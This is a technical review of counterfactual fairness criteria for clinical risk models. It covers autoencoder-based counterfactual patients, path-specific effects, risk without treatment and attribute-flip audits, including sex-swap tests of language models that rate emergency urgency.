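The next table gives the average size of the unweighted penalty term in the models with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

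| Outcome | A | Weight 0 | Weight 10 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Race | 0.024 | 0.000024 | about 970-fold |
| Long stay | Gender | 0.100 | 0.0000098 | about 10,000-fold |
| Long stay | Age | 0.107 | 0.000020 | about 5,400-fold |
| Death | Race | 0.093 | 0.0000012 | about 76,000-fold |
| Death | Gender | 0.036 | 0.0000001 | about 350,000-fold |
| Death | Age | 0.223 | 0.0000009 | about 260,000-fold |

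For long stays, with race as the sensitive attribute A, the measured unfairness falls almost to zero while AUROC stays within 0.002 of 0.843. The fair models are slightly less accurate than the baseline model, but this gap exists even when the penalty's weight is zero.

Predictions of death lose more accuracy than predictions of long stays. With race as the sensitive attribute A, AUROC falls by 0.034 with no penalty and by another 0.059 at the strongest penalty. The area under the precision-recall curve drops from 0.267 to 0.193 with no penalty and then stays between 0.186 and 0.197 as the penalty increases, so the penalty itself barely changes this measure.

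With race as A, the fair models also have worse Brier scores than the baseline model. The baseline scores 0.0206, four of the five fair models score between 0.0241 and 0.0254, and the fifth scores 0.0228. A model that gave every patient the average risk of death, 2.3%, would score about 0.0225. The fair models still rank patients far better than chance, but their predicted probabilities are no more accurate overall than a single number for everyone, so a hospital could not rely on them as they are.

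### How much of the loss comes from fairness

The fair models differ from the baseline model in several ways besides the penalty. Their input is the 128-number latent code instead of the patient's record, so they can't use any information the encoder discards. The code is also a single random draw for each patient, which adds noise to every prediction. Kusner and colleagues averaged their Level 2 predictions over many draws.

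The team also used different criteria to select the baseline and fair models. They chose the baseline model for its low prediction error, but at each penalty weight they chose the fair model with the smallest penalty term on the validation data, regardless of accuracy. That rule favours models that give everyone nearly the same prediction.

The weight on simulated patients, λ₁, varied between models. For deaths with race as A, the chosen model with no fairness penalty had a λ₁ of 10, so errors on simulated patients counted far more than errors on real ones. Therefore, not all of the unpenalised models are plain predictors built on the latent code.

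Pfohl and colleagues list the settings of every chosen model, so a few models can be compared more cleanly. For predicting death with age as A, the models with penalty weights of 0 and 0.01 share all their other listed settings, and λ₁ is zero in both. AUROC falls from 0.893 in the baseline model to 0.869 with a weight of 0 and 0.829 with a weight of 0.01. So 0.024 of the drop comes from the latent code and the choice of model, and another 0.040 appears when the smallest penalty is added.

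For long stays with age as A, the models with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 also differ only in the penalty term, which shrinks from 0.040 to 0.0003 while AUROC stays at 0.836. Within this range, fairness improves with no measurable loss in predictive performance.

The study's largest drop in AUROC was to 0.760, for deaths with gender as A and a penalty weight of 10. A failure of training under a heavy penalty probably explains this better than a conflict between fairness and accuracy. At a weight of 1, AUROC was still 0.872 and the penalty term was only 0.0000034, which corresponds to a typical change of well under 1% in the odds of death. A network that ignored gender could make nearly the same predictions and would have no penalty. Raising the weight to 10 therefore removed almost no unfairness but lowered AUROC by 0.112.

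### Results by group

Before the penalty was added, changing a Black patient's race to any other value lowered the predicted risk of a long stay on average, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it, even when the real patient and the simulated counterpart had the same outcome. Predictions of death showed a similar pattern for patients of unknown race. Modest penalties greatly reduced these differences.

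For long stays with race as A, AUROC under the strongest penalty fell from 0.838 to 0.823 among Black patients and from 0.847 to 0.837 among white patients. It did not fall among patients in the "other" category (0.824 in the baseline model and 0.827 in the fair one). The gap in accuracy between Black and white patients was therefore slightly larger in the fair model than in the baseline model.

The results for deaths are too unstable to interpret in small groups. Based on the death rates, only about 10 Black patients and about 11 patients aged 18 to 29 in the test set died, compared with about 150 white patients.

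| Group | Baseline | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| Black | 0.899 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.890 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.830 | 0.807 | 0.642 | 0.675 | 0.629 | 0.836 |

With 10 deaths in a group, the rank of each one determines a tenth of the AUROC. Predictions for the youngest patients appear to be poor under weak penalties and best of all under the strongest, which is hard to explain except by chance. The apparent advantage of Black patients over white patients under strong penalties could be chance too. The tables have no confidence intervals, and even the full test set contains only about 300 deaths, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the overall results for deaths may also be due to chance.

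### Whether the simulated patients are right

The fairness results depend on the autoencoder because it produced the counterfactual patients for both training and the final test. Pfohl and colleagues do not claim identification and warn that a model they score as fair may be unfair in reality. Two later studies tested similar autoencoders on data where the researchers could compute the right answer.

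*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) examined the original causal effect autoencoder. The autoencoder estimated a treatment's effect correctly when all the variables were normally distributed. When the hidden cause was binary, its estimate stayed wrong however much data it had, because it assumed a normal distribution.

Duplicated variables caused another failure. Reconstructing them dominated the autoencoder's training so much that it represented the hidden cause poorly. Halving the reconstruction weight fixed this in a simple simulation, but no weight gave consistently correct results in data based on a study of premature infants. Health records contain many near-duplicates, such as a diagnosis and the drug usually prescribed for it. The Stanford team weighted the error in the reconstructed record by 1,000 and the error in the outcome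 by 10 to make all parts of the loss similar in size. This is sensible for training but does not ensure correct counterfactuals. The evidence is indirect, since Rissanen and Marttinen estimated average treatment effects under a different causal graph.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, tested the Stanford version itself. They object that forcing u to be independent of A removes from u everything associated with A, including what A does not cause. If white patients are older on average, for example, u loses some information about age, one of the best predictors of death.

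Their own autoencoder has two latent codes. The code for the features that A affects must be independent of A, while the code for the remaining features may be correlated with it. In census data with gender as A, they put the true effect of gender on the probability of a high income at 19.4 percentage points. The Stanford version gave 14.8 points and theirs gave 18.3. An autoencoder that understates the effect of A makes a model look fairer than it is. However, using two codes requires deciding which features A affects, and in the Stanford graph A affects the whole record.

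### Later use on health records

In *A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder*, Liu, Li and Yu (2023) compared their own method with the Stanford method on other data. They predicted long stays and readmissions for 96,441 hip-replacement and 156,292 knee-replacement patients, with race and gender as sensitive attributes. The Stanford method had a lower AUROC than a standard neural network on all four tasks, by 0.011 to 0.029.

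This agrees with the original finding that the method loses some accuracy, but it does not replicate the fairness result. Liu and colleagues used a group measure of fairness, the difference in AUROC between groups. For long stays after hip replacement, the difference between white and non-white patients was so small that it hardly needed correcting, and it fell from 0.0015 to 0.0014.

Liu and colleagues' model also uses an autoencoder to infer a latent code for each hospital visit, but its predictor receives the record and the demographic variables as well as the code. It matched or slightly exceeded the standard network's AUROC on all four surgical tasks, which fits the suspicion that the Stanford models lost accuracy partly because they could not use the record. The fairness requirement was also weaker, because Liu and colleagues define fairness counterfactually but train with attribute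 flips. The model's predictions can therefore still reflect any effect of race or gender that passes through the record.

Two members of the Stanford team turned to group criteria. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested group-fairness penalties on the same two outcomes, among others, and found that they also reduced performance. They warn that group criteria cannot detect or correct causal problems such as a badly chosen or badly measured outcome. Other researchers kept the causal approach but separated the effects of A by path, as *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes. In a policy brief, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah advise that if a model does not promote health equity, it may be appropriate not to use an algorithm.

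## Clinical models judged by separate causal paths or by untreated outcomes

Clinical researchers have tried two criteria in place of full counterfactual fairness. Path-specific fairness forbids only the effects of the protected attribute A along unfair causal paths. Counterfactual equalized odds leaves A unchanged and measures the model's errors against the outcome each patient would have had without treatment.

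### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Suppose a model flags patients at high risk of a heart attack, and A is sex. The clinical record, W, contains blood pressure and cholesterol, which sex affects. The men in the data are also older than the women on average, although sex does not cause age. The model flags 20% of men and 10% of women. Three hypothetical populations help to explain this gap of 10 percentage points:

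| Hypothetical population | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Everyone is female, with the record they would have as a woman | 11% |
| Everyone is male, but with the record they would have as a woman | 13% |
| Everyone is male, with the record they would have as a man | 18% |

The direct effect is 2 points, the difference between the first two rows. The indirect effect, which runs through the record, is 5 points, the difference between the last two rows. The remaining 3 points are the spurious effect, which comes from the difference in age.

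In symbols, let Ŷ(a, W(a′)) be the prediction when A is a and the record takes the values it would have had under a′. Then

direct effect = P( Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 ) − P( Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1 )

indirect effect = P( Ŷ(1, W(1)) = 1 ) − P( Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 )

and the spurious effect is whatever part of the observed gap these two leave unexplained.

A cardiologist would probably accept the indirect effect, because high blood pressure raises the risk. The direct effect is harder to defend if it arises only because doctors recognise heart attacks more readily in men. A path-specific rule could forbid the direct effect and allow the indirect one. But if the record also listed past referrals to specialists, the 5-point indirect effect would combine the effects of blood pressure and doctors' earlier decisions without separating them.

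### Sorting a medical record into four groups

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, applied this approach to four diseases. They used the standard fairness model, a causal graph from Plečko and Bareinboim, who also used these three routes to calculate path-specific excess losses. The graph needs only four groups of variables, so nobody has to work out how thousands of diagnoses and drugs affect each other:

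- A is the sensitive attribute.
- Y is the outcome, here a recorded diagnosis.
- W is the clinical record, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab tests, or a list of numbers that a neural network has computed from them.
- Z holds background variables, namely other demographic details, illnesses known at the start of a visit, and how often the patient uses health care.

A may affect W and Y, and W may affect Y. Z may affect W and Y and may be correlated with A, but A does not cause Z.

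Visit frequency is in Z because hospitals record data only when people come in. A patient with few visits may be healthy, or may be uninsured, live far away or distrust doctors. Records rarely contain those reasons, so Kashyap and colleagues used the number of visits as a rough stand-in for them. For three of the diseases, they counted the days per year on which a patient had a visit, diagnosis or procedure. For schizophrenia, they used ten separate counts for settings such as outpatient clinics and hospital wards.

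This placement affects the results. If racial discrimination makes people visit doctors less often, visit frequency is a consequence of race and belongs in W. If it were left in Z, part of the effect of race would be treated as spurious, and a hospital that corrected only direct and indirect effects would not remove that part.

### Estimating the effects in long records

Kashyap and colleagues estimated the effects with doubly robust methods, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of group membership. The estimate is correct in large samples if either model is correct. To test how well this works with long records, they simulated patients using a neural network for each arrow in the graph, so they could compare the estimates with the true effects.

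With 750 features in W and 10,000 patients, the average error was 79% of the true direct effect and 124% of the true indirect effect. With 100,000 patients, the errors were still 32% and 53%. The best remedy was to keep only the 20% of features that mattered most for predicting the outcome. A feature's importance was measured by how much worse predictions became when its values were shuffled. With 750 features and 100,000 patients, keeping only the most important features cut the errors to 11% and 18%.

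The remedy did not always work. With 1,250 features and 100,000 patients, it raised the error in the direct effect from 10% to 32% and in the indirect effect from 30% to 93%. The real records had 768 features for three of the diseases and 1,570 for schizophrenia. A hospital does not know the true effects, so it could not tell from its own data whether the remedy had reduced or increased the error.

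### Four diseases

The first three tasks used records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban academic medical center. A foundation model, a large neural network trained on patient histories in general, turned each history into 768 numbers. A logistic regression then made the prediction from these numbers, demographic details and visit frequency. The schizophrenia task used insurance data on 25 million Medicaid patients in 11 American states and a neural network trained only for that task.

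| Disease | Patients at risk | A | Known disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Had ischemic heart disease | Gender | Doctors miss more cases in women, whose symptoms often differ |
| Lupus | Had a symptom of lupus or a drug for it | Gender | Doctors are less likely to diagnose men with the same symptoms |
| Type 2 diabetes | Met criteria for raised risk | Race | Black people have higher rates, and some risk scores underestimate their risk |
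| Schizophrenia | Had a first diagnosis of psychosis | Race | Doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black people |

The next table compares, in percentage points, the effects in the recorded diagnoses with those in the baseline model's predictions. Positive direct effects mean higher rates for men or for Black patients.

| Disease | Direct, data | Direct, model | Indirect, data | Indirect, model | Spurious, data | Spurious, model |
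|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

For all four diseases, the direct effect is 2.4 to 24 times as large in the model as in the data. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the models introduce or worsen bias. Part of the increase may come from the threshold they used to turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. They chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, which for a rare disease flags far more patients than doctors diagnose. If doctors diagnose 1% of men and 0.8% of women, while a model flags 30% and 24%, the ratio between the sexes is unchanged but the gap grows from 0.2 to 6 percentage points.

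The signs of the indirect effects are also unreliable, so their sizes are more informative than their directions. The paper's formula reverses the sign used above, and its text gives a positive value opposite meanings for heart attacks and diabetes.

### No method was best for every disease

For each disease, Kashyap and colleagues chose which effects to reduce by comparing the data, the baseline model and the medical literature. They targeted the direct and indirect effects for heart attacks and diabetes, the direct effect for lupus, and the direct effect followed by the spurious one for schizophrenia. They then compared several remedies:

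- removing race and gender from the inputs
- removing the features whose averages differed most between the groups
- greedy selection, which keeps features that predict well and differ little between the groups
- causally fair resampling, which learns adjusted distributions of A and the record and averages predictions over them
- a training penalty on one of the three effects or on all of them, an approach that other researchers have adapted to chest X-rays
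- a training penalty for violating equalized odds
- a learned representation of the record that hides A

The first table gives the AUROC of each method, leaving out the penalties on single effects.

| Method | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.759 |
| Race and gender removed | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.756 |
| Most unequal features removed | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.641 | 0.698 |
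| Greedy selection | 0.757 | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| Resampling | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| Penalty on all three effects | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.739 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.479 | 0.618 | 0.492 | 0.431 |
| Learned representation | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 |

The second gives the targeted effects in percentage points. It omits the learned representation, which did little better than guessing.

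| Method | Heart attack, direct | Heart attack, indirect | Lupus, direct | Diabetes, direct | Diabetes, indirect | Schizophrenia, direct | Schizophrenia, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3 | 15.3 | −3.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 12.0 | −6.9 |
| Race and gender removed | 5.8 | 14.9 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.4 | −6.6 |
| Most unequal features removed | −0.6 | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −4.2 |
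| Greedy selection | −0.5 | 7.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −6.3 |
| Resampling | 0.7 | 10.7 | −2.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | −6.1 |
| Penalty on all three effects | −3.2 | 2.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −6.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

For heart attacks, resampling removed nearly all of the direct effect and lowered AUROC by only 0.004, but it left most of the indirect effect. Greedy selection halved the indirect effect and lowered AUROC by 0.055. Removing the most unequal features cut the indirect effect to 2.7 points and lowered AUROC by 0.117. For diabetes, the penalty on all three effects brought both targeted effects close to zero and lowered AUROC by 0.034. Resampling had the highest AUROC but left more than half of each effect.

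For schizophrenia, greedy selection removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing race and gender did nearly as well, but both methods raised the indirect effect from 1.5 points to about 4. Targeting a single path could also make another worse. Penalizing only the spurious effect reduced its size from 6.9 points to 5.4 but raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 19.4.

Kashyap and colleagues suggest that removing features works because medical records are repetitive, so when a model loses one sign of poor health, other features often carry the same information. They also report that the methods not based on causal models could not keep reasonable accuracy. For lupus, however, the equalized odds penalty had nearly the same AUROC as the baseline and a direct effect close to zero. The lupus results are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.565 to 0.678 for the baseline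 AUROC.

The row for models without race and gender provides a check on the estimates. These models cannot have a direct effect, because changing A while holding the record and visit frequency fixed changes none of their inputs. Yet the estimated direct effects are 5.8 points for heart attacks, −8.9 for lupus and 4.7 for diabetes, with confidence intervals that all exclude zero. The reduction in features is a likely cause, because if the estimation uses only part of the record, any influence of A through the rest looks like a direct effect. The estimates for these three diseases may therefore be wrong by several points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. The interval for schizophrenia includes zero, so the finding that greedy selection removed the direct effect for that disease is more believable.

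The effects also compare only two groups at a time, and a method that reduces the gap between Black and white patients can create one for another group. In the data, having a race that was missing or recorded as "other" was not correlated with diabetes, but it was positively correlated with the predictions of both adjusted models that Kashyap and colleagues examined.

### Risk without treatment

Everything so far has compared predictions with recorded outcomes, which depend on how doctors treated the patients. If a hospital wants a risk score to help it decide whom to treat, it needs to know what would happen to each patient without the treatment.

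Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, redefined the usual accuracy and fairness measures around this quantity. Write Y⁰ for the outcome a person would have without treatment. A model satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if

P( Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = a )

is the same in every group a, both for people who would have the bad outcome if untreated (y = 1) and for people who would not (y = 0). Nothing in this definition changes anyone's race or sex.

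A model can meet ordinary equalized odds and fail this counterfactual version, as in the following example, adapted from a simulation in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022). In both groups, the model misses 20% of the events that actually occur and flags 10% of the patients who have no event. The treatment never causes an event. Doctors treat a larger share of the patients who need it in group 2, and the treatment works better in that group.

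| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would have the event if untreated | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Treated, among these | 800 | 2,400 |
| Events that treatment prevents | 160 | 1,200 |
| Events that occur | 1,840 | 2,800 |
| Missed among events that occur | 368 (20%) | 560 (20%) |
| Not flagged among prevented events | 144 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged among all who needed treatment | 512 (25.6%) | 1,640 (41%) |

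The observed error rates are equal in the two groups. But patients whose event was prevented by treatment are recorded as healthy, and the model flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for other patients without an event. When they are counted as needing treatment, the model misses 41% of the patients who needed it in group 2 and 25.6% in group 1. If the hospital used the score to decide whom to treat, it would withhold an effective treatment from many people in group 2.

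An accurate model can also look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and everyone who gets tutoring passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor appears to raise false alarms about boys, because the boys it flags pass with tutoring.

### Correcting the wrong error rates

Coston and colleagues also showed that a standard fairness correction can create unfairness. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same untreated risk. The treatment cut that risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. They measured missed risk as the average of one minus the score among people who had the bad outcome, or would have had it if untreated.

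| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction, observed outcomes | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Before correction, untreated outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After correction, observed outcomes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After correction, untreated outcomes | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The original model was already fair when judged by untreated outcomes. Equalizing the observed rates made it less accurate for both groups and worse for the group that had received less treatment. Coston and colleagues proved that a model that meets ordinary equalized odds is guaranteed to meet the counterfactual version only under a balance condition on treatments and outcomes. This condition is unlikely to hold if equally sick people in different groups have different chances of treatment, or if the treatment works better in one group.

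The real data came from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where the "treatment" was an investigation. If staff had investigated the same share of calls as they did at the time, a model trained on recorded outcomes would have screened out nearly half of the cases serious enough that authorities later removed the child from home. A model that predicted risk in the absence of an investigation caught 73% of these cases.

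Since nobody observes Y⁰ for treated patients, researchers must estimate it. One method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones, so an untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four people. The data must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated. If a doctor treated a patient partly because the patient looked frail, but didn't record the frailty, the estimate could be wrong.

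Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova point out in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* that a model trained only on untreated patients underestimates risk if decision-makers treated the riskiest patients based on information the model is not allowed to use.

### A COVID-19 model and overlapping groups

Wastvedt and colleagues extended counterfactual equalized odds to combinations of characteristics, such as race and age. They calculate the difference in error rates between every pair of groups and summarise these differences by their average, maximum and variance. The average can hide one group for which the model performs very badly, but the maximum would reveal it.

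Differences can arise by chance when groups are small, so the team also devised an unfairness value (u-value). They shuffle the group labels among patients many times, which breaks any link between group and error. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the measure calculated with the real labels exceeds the one calculated with the shuffled labels by more than a chosen tolerance. A u-value near 1 indicates unfairness beyond the tolerance, and a value near 0 is evidence against it.

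Wastvedt and colleagues tested a model that a large health system in the American Midwest had used to predict severe disease during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its scores helped staff decide whether to transfer patients to hospitals set aside for COVID-19. The health system had trained the model on 1,469 patients. Wastvedt and colleagues evaluated it on 3,519 others, with transfer as the treatment and death or readmission within 30 days as the outcome. They compared six groups defined by race (white, Black or other) and age (under 55, or 55 and older).

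With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and maximum differences both had large u-values. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age group. The age differences are hard to interpret because older patients are at higher risk from COVID-19, and a single alarm threshold generally produces different error rates for groups with different levels of risk, even if every predicted probability is correct. The evaluation also used a different outcome from the one the model was built to predict.

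The variance measure passed the test, but this is weak evidence of fairness. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can hardly exceed 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.1 would permit very uneven error rates.

The data contained too few patients for several comparisons. The team could not calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate of younger Black patients, and the "other" category combined Asian, American Indian and other patients. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), the team developed estimates that draw on patients from all groups and applied them to 3,649 patients of the same health system in five racial and ethnic groups. The new estimates were much more precise for Black patients, although only 11 of them were in the key category of missed cases. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the data, the confidence interval still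 ran from 0 to 1. The method assumes that group membership adds no information about untreated risk once the model accounts for the patient's other data.

Analysts can also search for groups in which a model performs poorly, instead of choosing the groups in advance. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) split patients repeatedly, each time using the characteristic that best separates patients whose untreated risk the model overestimates from those whose risk it underestimates. They tested six models that predict death after a heart attack on data from a large clinical trial. The models' performance varied consistently with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

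### Two criteria with one name

Coston, Wastvedt and their colleagues call their approach counterfactual fairness, the name Kusner and colleagues gave to a criterion about changing the protected attribute A. The same model can be fair under one definition and unfair under the other.

Suppose two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, each have 100 patients in poor underlying health and 100 in good underlying health. Without treatment, 50 of the patients in poor health and 10 of those in good health would have a heart attack if A = 0. Worse living conditions raise these numbers to 70 and 30 if A = 1. A model that flags everyone in poor underlying health ignores A and everything A causes, so it satisfies the criterion of Kusner and colleagues. But it violates counterfactual equalized odds because it misses 10 of 60 heart attacks (17%) when A = 0 and 30 of 100 (30%) when A = 1. A perfect predictor of untreated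 heart attacks would satisfy counterfactual equalized odds but violate Kusner and colleagues' criterion, because A changes some patients' outcomes.

Coston and colleagues argue that the original criterion can do harm when a score decides who gets help. They describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been male would lower her predicted risk, so she might not get a tutor. Their argument applies to any hospital that rations a beneficial treatment. It is weaker where a high score leads to a penalty, such as a higher insurance premium.

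The Stanford team's individual equalized counterfactual odds belongs with the original counterfactual fairness criterion, because it compares a patient with a simulated patient whose protected attribute A is different. It is not a treatment-based criterion, despite its similar name.

Researchers sometimes mix the two meanings. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) reimplement the methods of Wastvedt and colleagues in software and describe its measures as showing how predictions would differ if patients were randomly assigned other identities. Wastvedt and colleagues had explicitly rejected counterfactuals about race and gender, partly because the causal assumptions are hard to justify. They had shuffled labels only to see what results chance would produce.

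Souligne and Subbian tested a model that predicts glaucoma surgery with an AUROC of 0.709. True positive rates differed by up to 33 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender, but the u-values were close to zero, which they interpret as a sign that the gaps could be due to chance. They advise caution because race and gender were only weakly associated with surgery in their data. These u-values cannot establish that the model is counterfactually fair in the original sense, because shuffling labels does not recompute the health record a patient would have had as a member of another group.

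## Clinical tests that change the recorded race or sex of a patient

Many clinical studies that cite counterfactual fairness use the attribute flip, which changes only a patient's recorded race or sex, instead of a causal graph. The flip is easy to run and works on any model that takes the attribute as an input. But, as in the lab score example, it misses any effect of race that reaches the prediction through other entries in the record, such as insurance or past diagnoses.

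### Waiting times in an emergency department

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, predicted which emergency patients would wait 30 minutes or more for an examination room. They used 173,856 adult visits to one urban American hospital between 2019 and 2021, all of middling urgency, and 48% of them involved a long wait. Their model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Its inputs included sex, race, insurance, language, crowding, vital signs and how the patient arrived. On the 30% of visits held back for testing, it had an AUROC of 0.81, but its error rates differed between groups:

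| Patients | Long waits missed | Short waits wrongly flagged as long |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 24% | 26% |
| Women | 18% | 33% |
| White | 24% | 25% |
| Black | 24% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 38% |
| Insured | 23% | 26% |
| Uninsured | 17% | 35% |

The team then changed women to men, Black patients to white, Hispanic patients to white, and uninsured patients to insured, one change at a time. After each change, accuracy was 0.75 and the false negative rate was 0.21, the same as for the unaltered data. The paper describes the false negative rates as improved, but none is below 0.21.

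The flip results are consistent with the group differences. Long waits were more common among Hispanic patients (54%) than among white patients (44%), so a model with one threshold for everyone will tend to flag more Hispanic patients, catching more long waits and raising more false alarms. The model can pick up this difference from other inputs, such as language. Spanish speakers had long waits on 56% of their visits, and the flip changes a Spanish-speaking patient's record from Hispanic to white but leaves the language unchanged.

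### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed predictions

Wang and colleagues present the flips as a test of fairness to individuals, but they report only averages. Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 women, half of whom wait a long time, and an analyst then changes their recorded sex to male:

| | Flagged before | Lose the flag | Gain a flag | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women with long waits | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
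| 50 women with short waits | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

After the flip, accuracy stays at 75%, the false negative rate at 20%, and the false positive rate at 30%, but the prediction changes for 50 of the 100 women. The counterfactual disparity, the share of predictions that change when the counterfactual record replaces the original, is therefore 50%. If no prediction had changed, the disparity would be zero and the three averages would be the same. The averages would reveal a large shift in one direction, because flagging many more people would lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate.

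In *Predicting Anticipated Telehealth Use*, Wang and Sambamoorthi (2026) used a survey of 2,081 American adults to predict who would be unwilling to have another remote appointment. Changing the recorded sex altered 2.4% of predictions, and changing race or ethnicity altered 1.3%, although comparisons between groups still showed disparities. They suggest that a rate below 3 to 5% is a reasonable target. But only 8% of respondents were unwilling, so altering even 2.4% of predictions could affect a sizeable share of the people the model flags.

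### Language models that judge urgency

Researchers now also use flips to test language models on written case descriptions. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models rated the urgency of each description from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In the table, the urgent gap is the difference between the shares of women and men rated 1 or 2. The last column is the number of pairs in which the female version was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the male version was.

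| Model | Ratings changed by the swap | Ratings changed with name, age and sex removed | Urgent gap, in points | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 | 1.34 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.4 | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.4 | 1.11 |

The ratings show the same pattern as the earlier case of the 100 women. Mistral's model rated the two versions of a patient's record differently in one pair out of eight, but it rated almost equal shares of women and men as urgent.

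Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each changed more than 5% of its ratings, a threshold they set in advance to allow for random variation. The third column casts doubt on this for three of the models. Removing name, age and sex makes the two versions of a pair identical, so any remaining change is noise. For Nemotron, DeepSeek and Mistral, identical texts produced about as many changes as the swap did, or more. The comparison is imperfect because shortening the text may itself make a model's ratings more or less consistent. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated ratings differed.

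DeepSeek's ratio still suggests a real bias. When the patient's recorded sex was swapped, the model rated the female version as less urgent than the male version about twice as often as the reverse. Removing the identifying details reduced the ratio to 1.00. Among the chest pain ratings that changed, 91 were less urgent for the woman and 10 were less urgent for the man.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why the rate of change can miss such an effect. Let p₀ be the probability that a model recommends an action for the original description, and p₁ the probability after the swap. If the model runs once on each version, then

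P(change) = ½ [ 2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁) ] + (p₁ − p₀)²

When a model can give different answers to the same input, the rate at which its answers change after a swap of race or sex has two parts. The first is the rate at which its answers to identical inputs differ, averaged over the two versions. The second is the square of the change in probability caused by the swap. If the swap raises the probability of admission from 50% to 60%, answers to identical inputs differ 49% of the time on average, and the swap adds just one percentage point. A rate of change no higher than the rate for identical inputs is therefore not evidence of fairness. Researchers should also test whether the changes favour one group.

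Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this noise between runs by running 16 invented cases ten times each. Their main model's action differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. They point out that changing a description tests whether certain words affect a model's output, and is not a causal counterfactual.

Other audits add details to a neutral description instead of swapping them. *mFARM* (2025) gives an example in which a small language model's answer changes from yes to no when the patient is described as male and Hispanic. One example doesn't show how often such changes occur. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tells the model to ignore matters such as housing or insurance, then adds one phrase about them at a time.

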